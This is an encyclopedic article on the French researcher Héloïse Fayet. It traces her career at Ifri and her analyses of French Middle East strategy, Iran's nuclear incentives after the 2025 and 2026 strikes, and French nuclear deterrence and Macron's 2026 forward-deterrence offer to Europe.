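# Héloïse Fayet: career and work on nuclear deterrence, the Middle East and artificial intelligence

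## Education, government service and the move to Ifri

Héloïse Fayet is a French researcher who studies nuclear weapons and military competition in the Middle East. She heads the Deterrence and Proliferation programme at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a Paris think tank. She previously worked as a Middle East analyst at the French Ministry of the Armed Forces and at France's national cybersecurity agency. Her writing broadly covers three subjects: French strategy and the spread of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the role of French nuclear weapons in the defence of Europe, and the effect of new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, on relations between nuclear-armed states.

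She still held the post in autumn 2026. A podcast notice of 9 October 2026 on Ifri's *Watch and listen* page lists her as "Senior Research Fellow" and head of the programme, while Ifri's own biography lists her as "Research Fellow". "Senior" could reflect a promotion or loose wording, since the notice also gets the institute's name slightly wrong.

### The vocabulary of her field

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would do the attacker more harm than any gain could justify. A state's nuclear doctrine is its declared position on when and how it would use nuclear weapons. In much of her work, Fayet closely reads these doctrines.

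Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the missiles and materials needed for them, to more states. The main legal barrier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. In February 2026 the law professor Serge Sur listed some of the treaty's gaps for French deputies, in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Israel, India and Pakistan built their weapons outside the treaty, North Korea joined and then left, and the treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium, a step on one of the routes to a bomb.

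A second strike is nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack. Submarines are the classic means of launching one because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. One of Fayet's articles for Ifri covers nuclear propulsion, which helps these submarines avoid detection and stay at sea for long periods.

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first, because each trusts that it could retaliate after an attack. Missile defence can undermine this stability. Sur told the deputies that a country able to shield its whole territory would no longer fear retaliation and would be strongly tempted to strike first. For this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to leave most of their own territory exposed. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

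The committee's chair, Bruno Fuchs, cited estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the world had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, with about 3,900 deployed on missiles and aircraft and some 2,100 of those on high alert.

### Sciences Po and the ministry

Fayet studied at Sciences Po, the Paris university of political science. Ifri's *Héloïse Fayet* page lists a B.A. in political science and a dual master's degree in international security and journalism. According to Normandie pour la Paix, a peace and security forum where she has spoken, she also made several university stays in the Middle East, but the forum does not name the countries or years.

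She then specialised in the same region at the Ministry of the Armed Forces, where she spent "several years" according to Normandie pour la Paix. Ifri mentions the ministry and the cybersecurity agency in the same sentence, so it is unclear whether she also worked on the Middle East at the agency. Normandie pour la Paix doesn't mention the agency. None of her public biographies gives dates, an office, a rank or a description of duties for either job. The biographies list the ministry first, but this may not be the chronological order.

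The biographies all describe Fayet's government role as that of an analyst, someone who studies a subject and writes assessments for other people to act on. None describes her as a policy official who negotiated agreements or drafted doctrine. This matters when a newspaper mentions her government past alongside her comments on the French deterrent, because the only speciality on record from those years is the Middle East.

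She began teaching at Sciences Po in January 2022, according to Normandie pour la Paix, which does not name the course. It is unclear whether she was still in government service then.

### Joining Ifri

Fayet had joined Ifri by 17 November 2022, when the institute published her first known study for it, on France's strategic posture in the Middle East (Ifri, 2022). Ifri has not published the date of her arrival. A month after the study came out, Le Monde quoted her in an article about French troops in Jordan, which is available on Ifri's site. The newspaper described her as a specialist in the armed forces present in the Middle East and did not mention nuclear weapons in that description.

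Fayet also wrote papers for Ifri on subjects beyond the region. An older version of Ifri's *Héloïse Fayet* page summarises one on red teaming and foresight. In red teaming, a group thinks like an adversary to find weak points in its own side's plans. The paper used the Red Team Defence, an initiative of the Ministry of the Armed Forces, as its case study. Fayet treated such exercises as a way around military hierarchy, standardised thinking and cognitive bias, which can keep an army from considering some threats.

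She also co-wrote work on strategic signalling, the use of visible military activity to show an adversary one's strength and intentions. According to Ifri's summary, the examples included the large French exercise Orion 2023, the deployment of Leclerc tanks to Romania and the qualification firing of new missiles. This work was already close to the subject of deterrence, which depends on what an adversary believes.

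The date she took over the Deterrence and Proliferation programme is less certain than the date she joined Ifri, but she was its head by March 2025. Ifri's *Better know a nuke* page describes her as head in a notice for a podcast by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, and Ifri's *Media Interventions* list dates the episode to 6 March 2025. She may well have had the job earlier. The older version of her Ifri page already describes her as head, and the latest event on it that can be dated is the drone attack that killed three American soldiers in January 2024. But the page itself is undated, and Ifri could have revised the text without adding newer items.

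In their biographies of her, however, Normandie pour la Paix calls her the programme's "coordinator", and the European Leadership Network, a think tank on European security, writes that she "coordinates" it. This might reflect an earlier, more junior title. It might equally be a translation of her French title, *responsable du programme* (literally, the person responsible for the programme), which could be translated as "coordinator".

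### Ifri, its programme and its money

Ifri presents itself on its home page, *L'intelligence des relations internationales*, as the "premier think tank français depuis 1979", where "premier" can mean first or foremost. Fayet's programme is part of the institute's Security Studies Center, which Élie Tenenbaum directs. The centre's civilian researchers and serving officers on secondment write for governments, companies and the general public.

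On the page for its *Deterrence and Proliferation* programme, Ifri describes nuclear weapons as returning to the balance of power through the conflicts in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, while states modernise and enlarge their arsenals and arms control collapses. On arms control, Catherine Calothy, a senior official at the French foreign ministry, told the February 2026 hearing that New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired, leaving the two arsenals without a limit for the first time in a long while. The programme also publishes work by people other than Fayet, and its recent titles include a Pakistani view of nuclear deterrence and a paper on what French nuclear policy offers the Baltic states.

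Ifri is a foundation with public-utility status, a French legal category for bodies that serve the general interest. It relies largely on private donors, both companies and individuals, and has more than 90 French and international companies and organisations as partners in 2026. The French state is also a customer. Ifri and the Foundation for Strategic Research, another Paris think tank, run an Observatory of Future Conflicts for the army, navy and air force headquarters. Ifri also ran an observatory on East and Central Africa for the defence ministry from 2023 to 2025. Ifri's description of the Deterrence and Proliferation programme does not name a funder.

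Funding of this kind has drawn criticism. In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, both of Sciences Po, examined the donor lists of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and found that every one took money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Ifri, second in the world for foreign policy in the ranking they used, listed Airbus, MBDA, Naval Group and Thales, along with many governments, including France, the United States, Russia and China. Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed nine current or former think tank staff and four grant managers. By these accounts, direct censorship was rare and self-censorship common, but funders had a larger effect by choosing which questions and researchers to pay for in the first place. Responsible Statecraft (2023), an online foreign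 policy magazine, cited the study as evidence that donors shape the debate. The study proves little about Ifri in particular, because the donor lists date from around 2018 and 2019, the article gives no sums for Ifri, and the data cannot show which programme a donation reached. In their summary, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas wrote that they were worried about the makeup of the field as a whole and were not accusing every expert with such funding of poor or biased work. Ifri does not seem to have replied in public. It generally maintains that private donors guarantee its intellectual independence. One interviewee did think that having many donors made an analyst freer, while another thought that it only pushed everyone towards a banal consensus.

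Ifri also helps to train new specialists. It runs the Nuclear and Strategy Network – New Generation, created in September 2015, with the Foundation for Strategic Research and with support from the French government. French nuclear analysts work at both institutes and study the policy of the government that supports the network. The network is for students from the second year of a master's degree upwards and for young professionals, including diplomats, engineers and journalists, who want to learn more about military nuclear questions, especially deterrence and non-proliferation. Fayet has been a project manager for it, according to the European Leadership Network, which compares it to PONI, an American network for young nuclear specialists.

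### Other posts, journals and broadcasts

Outside Ifri, Fayet sits on the board of the French branch of Women in International Security, and Ifri describes her as an advocate for women in the security and defence industries. She is a member of the Younger Generation Leaders Network on Euro-Atlantic Security and an alumna of the International Visitor Leadership Program, a US State Department exchange scheme. She is also an associate researcher at Geode, a research centre that the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia places at the "University of Paris". The ICDS page *Héloïse Fayet*, updated on 24 March 2026, is the only one of her biographies to mention Geode. It also adds proliferation in Asia and Iranian foreign policy to her listed interests, alongside proliferation in the Middle East.

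Her articles have appeared in specialist journals in English and French. ICDS lists the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine on nuclear risk; *Survival*, a journal of international strategy; and *Politique étrangère*, Ifri's own review. In March 2024 she wrote about French nuclear doctrine for the French outlet *Le Rubicon*, as she notes in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (2026), an Ifri briefing on a speech by President Macron. Ifri also published her paper *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, lists her as a guest contributor.

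Journalists often quote her, and Ifri displays a selection of quotations from the Wall Street Journal, Politico and the Bulletin beside her biography. The podcasts she appears on have more varied audiences. She joined two other nuclear specialists, Emmanuelle Maitre and Liviu Horovitz, on an IISS episode in March 2025 to discuss the history of the French arsenal. The October 2026 episode of *Mildly Alarmed*, "Nuclear Weapons and AI: How Bad Is It?", covered artificial intelligence and the influence of social media on nuclear signalling.

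## French strategy and nuclear proliferation in the Middle East

Fayet had covered the Middle East as a ministry analyst. In *What Strategic Posture Should France Adopt in the Middle East?* (Ifri, 2022), she argued that France should stop organising its presence there around counterterrorism alone and prepare for competition between states. A month later, the journalist Élise Vincent interviewed her for Le Monde (*France's strategic thinking in the Middle East is at a standstill*) and asked what French troops were still doing in the region while attention was on Ukraine.

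### French forces in 2022

Fayet told Le Monde that France had about 2,000 military personnel in the Middle East, its second-largest deployment after Africa. About 600 belonged to Operation Chammal, the French part of the American-led campaign against the Islamic State group, and worked in Iraq, Syria and Jordan. Another 650 served in Lebanon with UNIFIL, the United Nations peacekeeping force. The remaining 650 were in Abu Dhabi, capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which France uses as a logistics hub. France and the UAE signed a defence agreement in 1995, and the French naval base in Abu Dhabi opened in 2009. According to Defense Magazine's *A French Naval Base in the Gulf Just Got Targeted*, it was the first base France had set up abroad in 50 years.

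According to Fayet, the two purposes of these forces were to fight terrorism and to protect French access both to oil and gas and to the sea route from the Mediterranean through the Red Sea to the Gulf.

### Why she thought the posture was out of date

Fayet's analysis starts with the United States. Ifri's summary of the study refers to both a "resizing" of the American presence and a "pulling out" that lets China and Russia in, which are different claims. She described a resizing to Le Monde. The United States had 36,000 troops in the region, down from a peak of 46,300 in 2017 but level with 2015. Numbers had fallen in Iraq but risen in Saudi Arabia. Washington was shifting its focus from terrorism to competition with other powers, and it still sold its partners plenty of weapons.

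Meanwhile, governments in the region were taking more responsibility for their own security. Fayet's main example was the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements by which the UAE, Bahrain and other Arab states normalised relations with Israel. The Accords also made Israel a new competitor for French arms makers. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Qatar and the UAE were among France's biggest customers, but they could buy from other countries, and in the summer of 2022 the UAE bought two Israeli air-defence systems. China had gained a container terminal in the port of Abu Dhabi, and its telecom company Huawei had won Emirati contracts. This led to a dispute with Washington, and the UAE lost a purchase of American F-35 fighters as a result.

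She was less sure that the Accords would last. A month before the study came out, Fayet (2022), in *« Axe Abraham » vs « Axe de la Résistance »*, a note for the Paris think tank IRIS, pointed out that Saudi Arabia had stayed out, that the unresolved Palestinian question strained Israel's relations with Gulf capitals, and that the Gulf states were wary of provoking Iran. (The note lists her as coordinator of Ifri's Deterrence and Proliferation programme, so she already had that role in October 2022.)

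She based her case against organising French strategy around counterterrorism on what France's partners wanted. She called the terrorist threat "almost eradicated", even though by her figures Islamic State claimed more than 1,100 attacks in Iraq alone in 2021. The number was falling every year, and the group could barely coordinate a large attack. The remaining threat was social and political, and neither Operation Chammal nor French special forces could remove it. Iraqi, Kurdish and Lebanese officials told foreigners that they needed specialised training, particular equipment and help in running their administrations more than money or soldiers.

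Partner governments had also learned to use the jihadist threat, describing it as growing when they wanted foreign help and as shrinking when their population objected to foreign troops. Fayet called the Western presence a "geopolitical rent", an income that local governments could draw from their position. The money and weapons that came with it risked deepening the social divisions that jihadists had exploited. She described France as the last Western country still putting counterterrorism first in the region, although it had begun to diversify, for instance through a "strategic dialogue" with Kuwait in February 2022.

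A fact-finding mission of the Assemblée nationale had already examined "l'après Chammal" (what should follow Chammal) and found that the operation was at a turning point as the Americans gradually disengaged. Fayet's point about the partners' incentives is a stronger reason for change, because it would apply even if the Americans had stayed.

The study has four main recommendations:

- France should give up its exclusive focus on counterterrorism.
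- It should redefine its strategy for choosing and working with partners.
- It should change the forces and arrangements it keeps on the ground.
- Its ministries should work together more closely, and perhaps with other European states, so that France can use all its means of influence and not only its army.

The last of these is probably the hardest. Fayet told Le Monde that France rarely offered the political and administrative help its partners wanted because it lacked "effective levers". She did not want France to drop counterterrorism altogether, because some French jihadists were still with Islamic State and others were in camps and prisons in Syria and Iraq. She expected special forces would always have some work to do.

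### Her premises after Gaza and the wars with Iran

The idea of an American withdrawal from the Middle East now looks wrong. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and, together with Israel, went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Fayet's wording, a resizing with a shift towards rival states, fits these events much better than "pulling out". The United States can still bring overwhelming force to the region, but it has had less success in getting the outcome it wants. In *Remodeling Middle East*, an article for Ifri's review, the former ambassador Denis Bauchard (2026) judged the 2026 attack a clear military and diplomatic failure and saw American influence in decline.

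Local governments have not taken charge of their own security as much as the study suggested. The 2026 war began without the six Gulf monarchies' knowledge, and IEMed (2026), a research institute in Barcelona, describes them as spectators of a conflict they could not control. They had bought weapons from several countries and signed agreements with several powers, but Iran still took control of the Strait of Hormuz on 30 March. Before the war, about 20% of the world's oil and a similar share of its liquefied natural gas passed freely through the strait. By July, IEMed put the average since the takeover at 5%, with Iran charging ships for passage.

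Fayet's October note treated the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians as a weak point of the Abraham Accords. This proved a better guide than her December 2022 interview with Le Monde, in which she said the conflict was "no longer of interest to anybody". Her remark was a fair enough description of diplomacy at the time, but the Gaza war began ten months later. Bauchard now sees two kinds of regional grouping forming, one centred on Israel and the other built on coexistence with Tehran, which is close to the divided Gulf that Fayet described.

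Her record on Syria and Russia is similarly mixed. She said that Syria was becoming a "frozen conflict", and two years later rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. But in the same answer she warned that the balance could change if Moscow had to move forces to Ukraine. The French institute FMES (2025) gives much the same explanation for his fall, saying that Russia put the Ukrainian front first and abandoned Assad after Israel had weakened his other backers, Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. Russia then had to negotiate with the rebels it had been fighting to keep its two bases on the coast. The study's premise that Russia was gaining ground in the region did not hold.

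China became more important, mostly as a trading partner. GRIP (2026), a Belgian peace research institute, describes China's official "neutrality" between Iran and Israel and its interests in Iranian energy and Israeli technology. Bauchard calls China's presence low-key. Fayet's October note described Iran as turning to China as its preferred partner. The two countries had signed a 25-year partnership, but it did not bring China into the war on Iran's side.

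Her central argument about French forces looks strongest. In 2024 the armed forces minister announced plans to cut troop numbers in Africa and send more to the UAE, as Army Recognition reported. When the 2026 war reached the Gulf, an attack targeted the French naval base in Abu Dhabi. According to AFP's *France deploys jets over UAE to protect its military bases* (2026), Rafale fighters flew over the Emirates to defend French bases against Iran. President Macron also announced the deployment of eight warships, two helicopter carriers and the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle to the eastern Mediterranean and the wider region. Arab News' *Why France is bolstering military presence in the Middle East* lists tasks other than counterterrorism: defence against drones and missiles, freedom of navigation, and if necessary the evacuation of French citizens, more than 400,000 of whom are in the Middle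 East. Much of the change was a response to an emergency, however, so it is hard to say that France followed her advice. The Abu Dhabi base has also become a risk as well as an asset, because French personnel there are within Iran's reach.

Fayet told Le Monde that French and European influence over Iran's nuclear programme was waning. Bauchard describes Europe's position in 2026 as one of "marginalization".

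### Iran before the strikes

In the October 2022 note, Fayet described Iran's regional network as large but increasingly hard to control. Iran had armed and advised militias in Iraq and Syria during the war against Islamic State, and these groups then developed their own sources of income, including smuggling and extortion. In January 2020, an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, who had coordinated several of the militias. His successor was less charismatic and had less authority and less cash to hand out. Iraqis began protesting against Iranian influence in October 2019, and the pro-Iranian bloc lost the October 2021 elections. In Yemen, the Houthis accepted Iranian weapons but largely ran their own policy.

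Diplomacy was one way for Iran to end this isolation. The 2015 nuclear agreement (JCPOA) had limited Iran's programme in return for sanctions relief until President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. Fayet wrote that a new deal had seemed very close in early 2022, but that talks in Doha in June and in Vienna in August failed to produce one. Iran wanted the United States to remove the Revolutionary Guards from its list of terrorist organisations. Israel and the Gulf states wanted limits on Iranian missiles and regional influence, which the 2015 agreement did not cover. Iran was also in dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Russia complicated the talks further by demanding guarantees for its own trade with Iran. Fayet wrote that Iran's ambitions were known to everyone, though it presented its programme as strictly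 civilian.

### Judging the damage from the air

Ifri's profile of Fayet quotes her telling the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was "difficult to assess the consequences of the strikes" on Iran's nuclear programme and facilities, because independent analyses of satellite imagery were not yet available. The quotation is undated but almost certainly refers to June 2025. She may have meant Israel's opening strikes in mid-June or the American bombing of 22 June. The profile lists the remark below a Wall Street Journal quotation that was on Ifri's *French defense policy* page by October 2025, so if the list runs from newest to oldest, the remark cannot be about the 2026 war.

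Independent analyses appeared within days but did not settle the question. The hardest case was Fordow, an enrichment plant built under a mountain. American officials said the US had dropped 12 bombs on it. PIR Center's *US Strikes on Iran* (2025), a damage assessment by a Russian research institute, counted six craters above the underground halls and found little or no visible damage to the surface buildings. Analysts could not tell from above how many bombs had hit the site or whether the centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) were still intact. IAEA inspectors could have checked, but Iran restricted their access.

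A photograph of a bombed site also cannot show what Iran keeps elsewhere. Jeffrey Lewis, who tracks Iranian facilities at the Middlebury Institute, told Brumfiel and Hurt (2025), in *Satellites show damage to Iran’s nuclear program*, that the strikes did not seem to have touched the enriched uranium. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* that the attacks had destroyed key infrastructure and expertise but had not eliminated the programme, and that the fate of the highly enriched uranium was unknown. CSIS found possible signs of renewed activity in later images and noted that whether Iran rebuilds is a political decision. Satellite images cannot show that decision, so although Fayet's caution was reasonable, waiting for better images could have answered only part of the question.

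### Iran's incentives to build a weapon

Fayet's fullest treatment of Iranian intentions is *The Evolving Role of Nuclear Rhetoric in Iran’s Strategic Calculus*, a memo for the research project PRISME that Ifri published on 3 July 2025, just after the twelve-day war. In it she examined public statements by Iranian politicians, officers and experts. Only a few had hinted at a bomb between 2018 and 2023, but such hints became much more common from early 2024, during the Gaza war and two direct Israeli attacks on Iran. In April 2025, just after Trump threatened to bomb Iran if negotiations failed, Ali Larijani, an adviser to then Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, said on state television that the country was not moving towards nuclear weapons but might be "forced" to reconsider.

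Fayet argued that outsiders should not dismiss Iranian talk about the bomb as posturing, because Iran's conventional deterrence was failing, the region had become more dangerous, and Iranian leaders had lost faith in the non-proliferation system. She saw the talk as both a warning to enemies and "performative deterrence", her term for trying to gain some of the protection of nuclear weapons by speaking about them in public. She thought that harsher language from Europe and the United States might have made Iran feel more threatened and so increased the risk of miscalculation.

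Other specialists had put more weight on the warning, telling RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, in 2024 that the statements were worrying but were probably meant to deter another attack on Iranian soil. The statements did not prevent the strikes of June 2025. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article on how Iran used being close to a bomb without having one, treats those strikes as proof that the strategy brought on the attack it was supposed to prevent. That result is compatible with Fayet's memo, but Iranian leaders could conclude from it either that they should stop hinting at a weapon or that they should stop hinting and build one.

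The memo remains her latest known statement on Iran's incentives. The 2026 publications on her Ifri page concern nuclear deterrence in Europe, and she has made no known statement on how the second war changed Iran's calculation. Later events give her reading some support. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Bloj's *Trump va-t-il de nouveau frapper les nucléaire iranien ?* (2026). By November, religious and political figures in Iran were openly calling for a change of nuclear doctrine, though Libnanews' *Iran : les appels à la bombe défient la doctrine* (2026) reported no official decision to build a weapon.

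The scholar Narges Bajoghli offers a serious alternative to this account, although she was not replying to Fayet. She told The Intercept that the 2026 war had shown that Iran's "real deterrence" was its ability to stop traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which can force political change much faster than a potential bomb. Much of Fayet's argument depends on the failure of conventional deterrence. If Bajoghli is right, that failure was temporary, and Iran needs a nuclear weapon less than it seemed to in July 2025. But the possibility of closing the strait did not prevent the attack of 28 February. It helped Iran only once the war had started, by making the war expensive for everyone else.

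Fayet does not seem to have responded to this view, but Menton and Tabaar (2026) in effect do in *Two wars later, Iran’s nuclear question is still on the table*. They accept that control of the strait may deter further attacks, and suggest that Tehran could use that protection to start quietly rebuilding its nuclear programme.

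## French nuclear weapons and the defence of Europe

Since 2024, Fayet has written repeatedly about whether French nuclear weapons can help protect other countries. She thinks they already do to some extent, though not in the way American weapons protect NATO allies. Her reasoning depends on the details of French doctrine.

### French doctrine

France carries its nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft. *La dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026), a brochure from the Ministry of the Armed Forces, describes four submarines based at Île Longue in Brittany, which carry ballistic missiles with a range of about 10,000 km. The navy has kept at least one submarine at sea at all times since 1972 to guarantee a second strike. The air force has two squadrons of Rafale fighters that can carry a supersonic nuclear cruise missile, and naval Rafales can launch the same missile from the aircraft carrier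 Charles de Gaulle. An adversary can watch crews move and arm the aircraft, whereas the submarines stay hidden. The president can recall an air raid at any point before giving the order to strike.

In 2008, President Nicolas Sarkozy said France kept its nuclear arsenal at a level of "strict sufficiency". This means France wants only enough weapons to inflict "unacceptable damage" and doesn't try to match the larger nuclear powers. That year it cut its stock to fewer than 300 warheads, half its Cold War maximum.

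These weapons protect France's "vital interests", which no president has defined precisely. An attacker who knew the exact limits of these interests could safely do anything short of them. The government already held in its 1972 defence white paper that these limits were necessarily vague and that France's interests extended beyond its borders.

If the line is vague, an adversary may misjudge it. The president could then order a single nuclear strike to warn the attacker that the nature of the conflict had changed and to give it a last chance to stop. France would not repeat the warning, because it rejects the idea of fighting a limited nuclear war in stages. Jean-Louis Lozier, a former commander of French missile submarines who now advises Ifri, gives a geographical reason for this in *How does France's nuclear deterrent contribute to the defense of Europe?* (2026). A nuclear war confined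 to Europe might look limited from another continent, but France would be in the middle of it.

Only the president can order a nuclear strike. The prime minister oversees the controls that keep the forces available to the president and prevent anyone else from using them.

### What Macron changed at Île Longue

French presidents usually give one speech on nuclear doctrine per term. In February 2020 Macron said that France's vital interests had a European dimension and invited other Europeans to discuss it, but little came of the offer. His speech of 2 March 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026), went considerably further.

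Macron ordered an increase in the number of warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026), and said that France would stop publishing the total. He gave no figure or date, though the armed forces minister later mentioned 2030 for the new warheads. In her April briefing on the speech for Ifri, Fayet explained that France still has the nuclear material from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War and can machine it again to make new ones. It could then put more warheads on each submarine missile or build more cruise missiles for its aircraft. Macron announced no additional submarines or Rafales.

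Macron also introduced forward deterrence (*dissuasion avancée*), under which allies can take part in French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear forces with conventional ones and, in some circumstances, host parts of those nuclear forces. He described aircraft scattered across the continent like "an archipelago of forces", which would complicate an enemy's planning. He named eight partners: the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Norway joined on 27 May.

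The rules for using the weapons stayed almost the same. France alone will continue to define its vital interests, and it keeps the single warning strike. Macron ruled out sharing the decision, planning or execution of a strike. He also refused to give allies a guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and leave adversaries with less to worry about.

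Fayet noticed that Macron did not use the phrase "strict sufficiency" and that he replaced "unacceptable damage" with a vaguer warning that no state, however vast, would recover. He also omitted the usual statement that France would aim at an enemy's "centres of power", which she thought might point to a wider list of targets. These changes in wording may matter less than she suggested, because the ministry still uses "unacceptable damage" and refers to a requirement of sufficiency in the June 2026 edition of its brochure. But it also states there that the president's latest speech is the only authority on doctrine.

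### Fayet's position before the speech

In March 2024 Fayet wrote an article for *Le Rubicon* whose title translates as "Why France will not offer Europe a 'nuclear umbrella'". That June she wrote *The Future of Europe's Strategic Deterrence is (also) at Sea* for the Italian think tank ISPI, and PubAffairs Bruxelles republished it. She argued that submarines were essential for retaliation but awkward for reassuring allies. The United States has 14 missile submarines and can send one to a South Korean port to show support, but France has four, and Fayet found it hard to imagine one visiting Gdansk.

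She did think submarines could send a signal. According to French media, France had three of its four ballistic missile submarines at sea in early March 2022, in response to President Putin's nuclear threats. She suggested inviting foreign leaders aboard, giving foreign naval officers long placements on nuclear submarines, and perhaps having France contribute more to NATO's nuclear exercises. Despite its title, the article gives good reasons for using aircraft to reassure allies, and Macron put aircraft at the centre of his offer two years later. He did not take up her suggestion about NATO. France still stays out of the alliance's nuclear mission, and the allies come to French exercises instead.

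That autumn, Fayet, Andrew Futter and Ulrich Kühn published *Towards a European Nuclear Deterrent* (2024) in the journal *Survival*. They set out French, British and German views on what Europe might do if the United States pulled back, so that governments could find common ground before a crisis. They concluded that a European deterrent without the United States would need national flexibility and European money that were "currently difficult to imagine".

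Fayet gave her clearest recommendations in April 2025, in a short answer for *Taking the Pulse*, a series by the think tank Carnegie. She dismissed the "fantasy of a Eurobomb" and wrote that France could do more to clarify its vital interests, because allies needed help to understand presidential speeches. She wanted Europeans to stop "obsessing over warhead numbers" and suggested that France start by sending more forces to NATO's eastern flank. Missile defence and long-range conventional weapons were also needed, she wrote. She described sharing nuclear decisions and stationing warheads abroad as "currently a no-go for Paris", a statement of French policy that left room for it to change.

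She also belonged to the European Nuclear Study Group, which compared five options for Europe in a report of February 2026:

- continued reliance on the United States;
- a larger role for British and French forces;
- a common European deterrent;
- new national arsenals;
- conventional deterrence alone.

Her own proposals combine the larger British and French role with heavy investment in conventional forces.

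### Whether the speech changed her mind

Three days after Macron spoke, Fayet described his speech in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as adapting a national instrument to a less stable Europe. In the article, *France has a new nuclear doctrine of 'forward deterrence' for Europe* (2026), she wrote that he had not revolutionised French doctrine and that there was "still no nuclear umbrella". Marcuz (2026) called forward deterrence a revolution in French nuclear policy in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO*, published in the same magazine in June. The two differ partly in focus, since the rules for using French weapons have hardly changed, but allies can now do things alongside French nuclear forces that were unthinkable a few years ago.

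The speech made Fayet's 2025 "no-go" on French warheads abroad partly out of date. It still applies to permanent stationing, but no longer to every French warhead on allied soil. In the *Bulletin* she pointed out that Macron had never explicitly mentioned sending warheads to other countries. Later that month, however, she and Darya Dolzikova wrote in *Macron Offers a Promising Vision for Nuclear Deterrence in Europe* (2026), for the London think tank RUSI, that France could deploy its strategic aircraft to allies in a crisis "with or without nuclear weapons". By April she had interviewed French officials and concluded that a nuclear-armed Rafale might stand alert in an allied country, but that France would not permanently store weapons there. She criticised newspapers for announcing that French nuclear weapons were going abroad.

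Fayet shifted her position on warhead numbers slightly. She accepted that a larger arsenal would help French missiles get through improving Russian defences, allow for the possibility that Russia and China might act together, and reassure allies. But she and Dolzikova still insisted that a nuclear power's posture mattered more than the size of its arsenal. Fayet was more critical of the new secrecy. She wrote that it might leave adversaries in doubt and give France more room in future arms control talks, but that France had been able to press other states to be open because it was open itself. She expected France to lose legitimacy among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

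Macron offered little of the clarity Fayet wanted on France's vital interests, saying that French red lines could not be legible. Ten days after the speech, in a second answer for *Taking the Pulse*, she still asked for "transparency around vital interests". In April she wrote that France's refusal to share its definition of these interests might become an obstacle for allies, and she hoped that the new consultation groups would discuss scenarios in which France might use its weapons. She seems to want France to be clearer with allies in private, since she also accepts that ambiguity helps deter adversaries.

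Her advice on the eastern flank had not changed when she wrote *French Forward Deterrence* for the Estonian think tank ICDS in May 2026. The paper examines what the policy offered Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Macron had named none of them, although they are among the countries most exposed to Russia. Fayet attributed this to their focus on conventional defence and American protection, and to their limited experience of nuclear policy. She argued that the omission did not leave them unprotected, because a Russian invasion of any of them would damage NATO's credibility and set a precedent that France could not ignore. The ministry takes the same position in its brochure, rejecting a "two-speed" Europe and stating that France's vital interests are not limited to the countries in the scheme.

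In 2026, France had more than 350 soldiers in Estonia and was commanding NATO's air policing mission in Lithuania. Fayet thought this presence "could easily be expanded". She also wanted France and the Baltic states to share intelligence and protect undersea cables. By this point she was recommending practical cooperation over further debate about doctrine.

### The gap between expectations and the offer

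European governments welcomed the speech, but Fayet saw a risk in raising their expectations again. Several of them wanted more than the conversations about a common "strategic culture" that Macron had proposed in 2020. Norway and Finland showed interest in the new offer, while Italian commentators complained that France had left their country out. France was offering consultations and exercises, but no guarantee or say in the decision. Fayet noted in April that no ally had publicly objected to the missing guarantee. She warned that the talks alone could overload the staff running them, and would matter only if they led to joint exercises and serious work on scenarios.

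France's conventional plans also lag behind its nuclear ones. Nuclear forces take about 13% of the annual defence budget, and Fayet considered their modernisation secure. The plans in Macron's speech also relied on European long-range missiles and a Franco-German early-warning system. The missile project, ELSA, had produced letters of intent and working groups since 2024, while the early-warning project, JEWEL, had barely begun. France was not developing a ground-launched long-range conventional missile because the government had yet to choose between two competing designs.

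### Can France credibly protect others?

Ulrich Kühn, Fayet's co-author in *Survival*, and other critics argue that France has neither the arsenal nor the political commitment to protect other countries credibly. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, welcomed a larger European contribution but said that French deterrence was made to "defend France". China Military Online's *France's nuclear deterrence can hardly sustain Europe's "strategic autonomy"* (2026), published ten days after France test-fired its newest submarine missile on 6 October, also cited the size of the arsenal and political commitments. China's armed forces have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but French history partly supports it. Lozier recalls that in 1987 Margaret Thatcher asked President François Mitterrand about using French nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded West Germany. Mitterrand replied that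 protecting West Germany was NATO's job, not France's.

France also built its own arsenal partly because it doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Estonians can reasonably ask whether a French president would take a similar risk to defend Tallinn.

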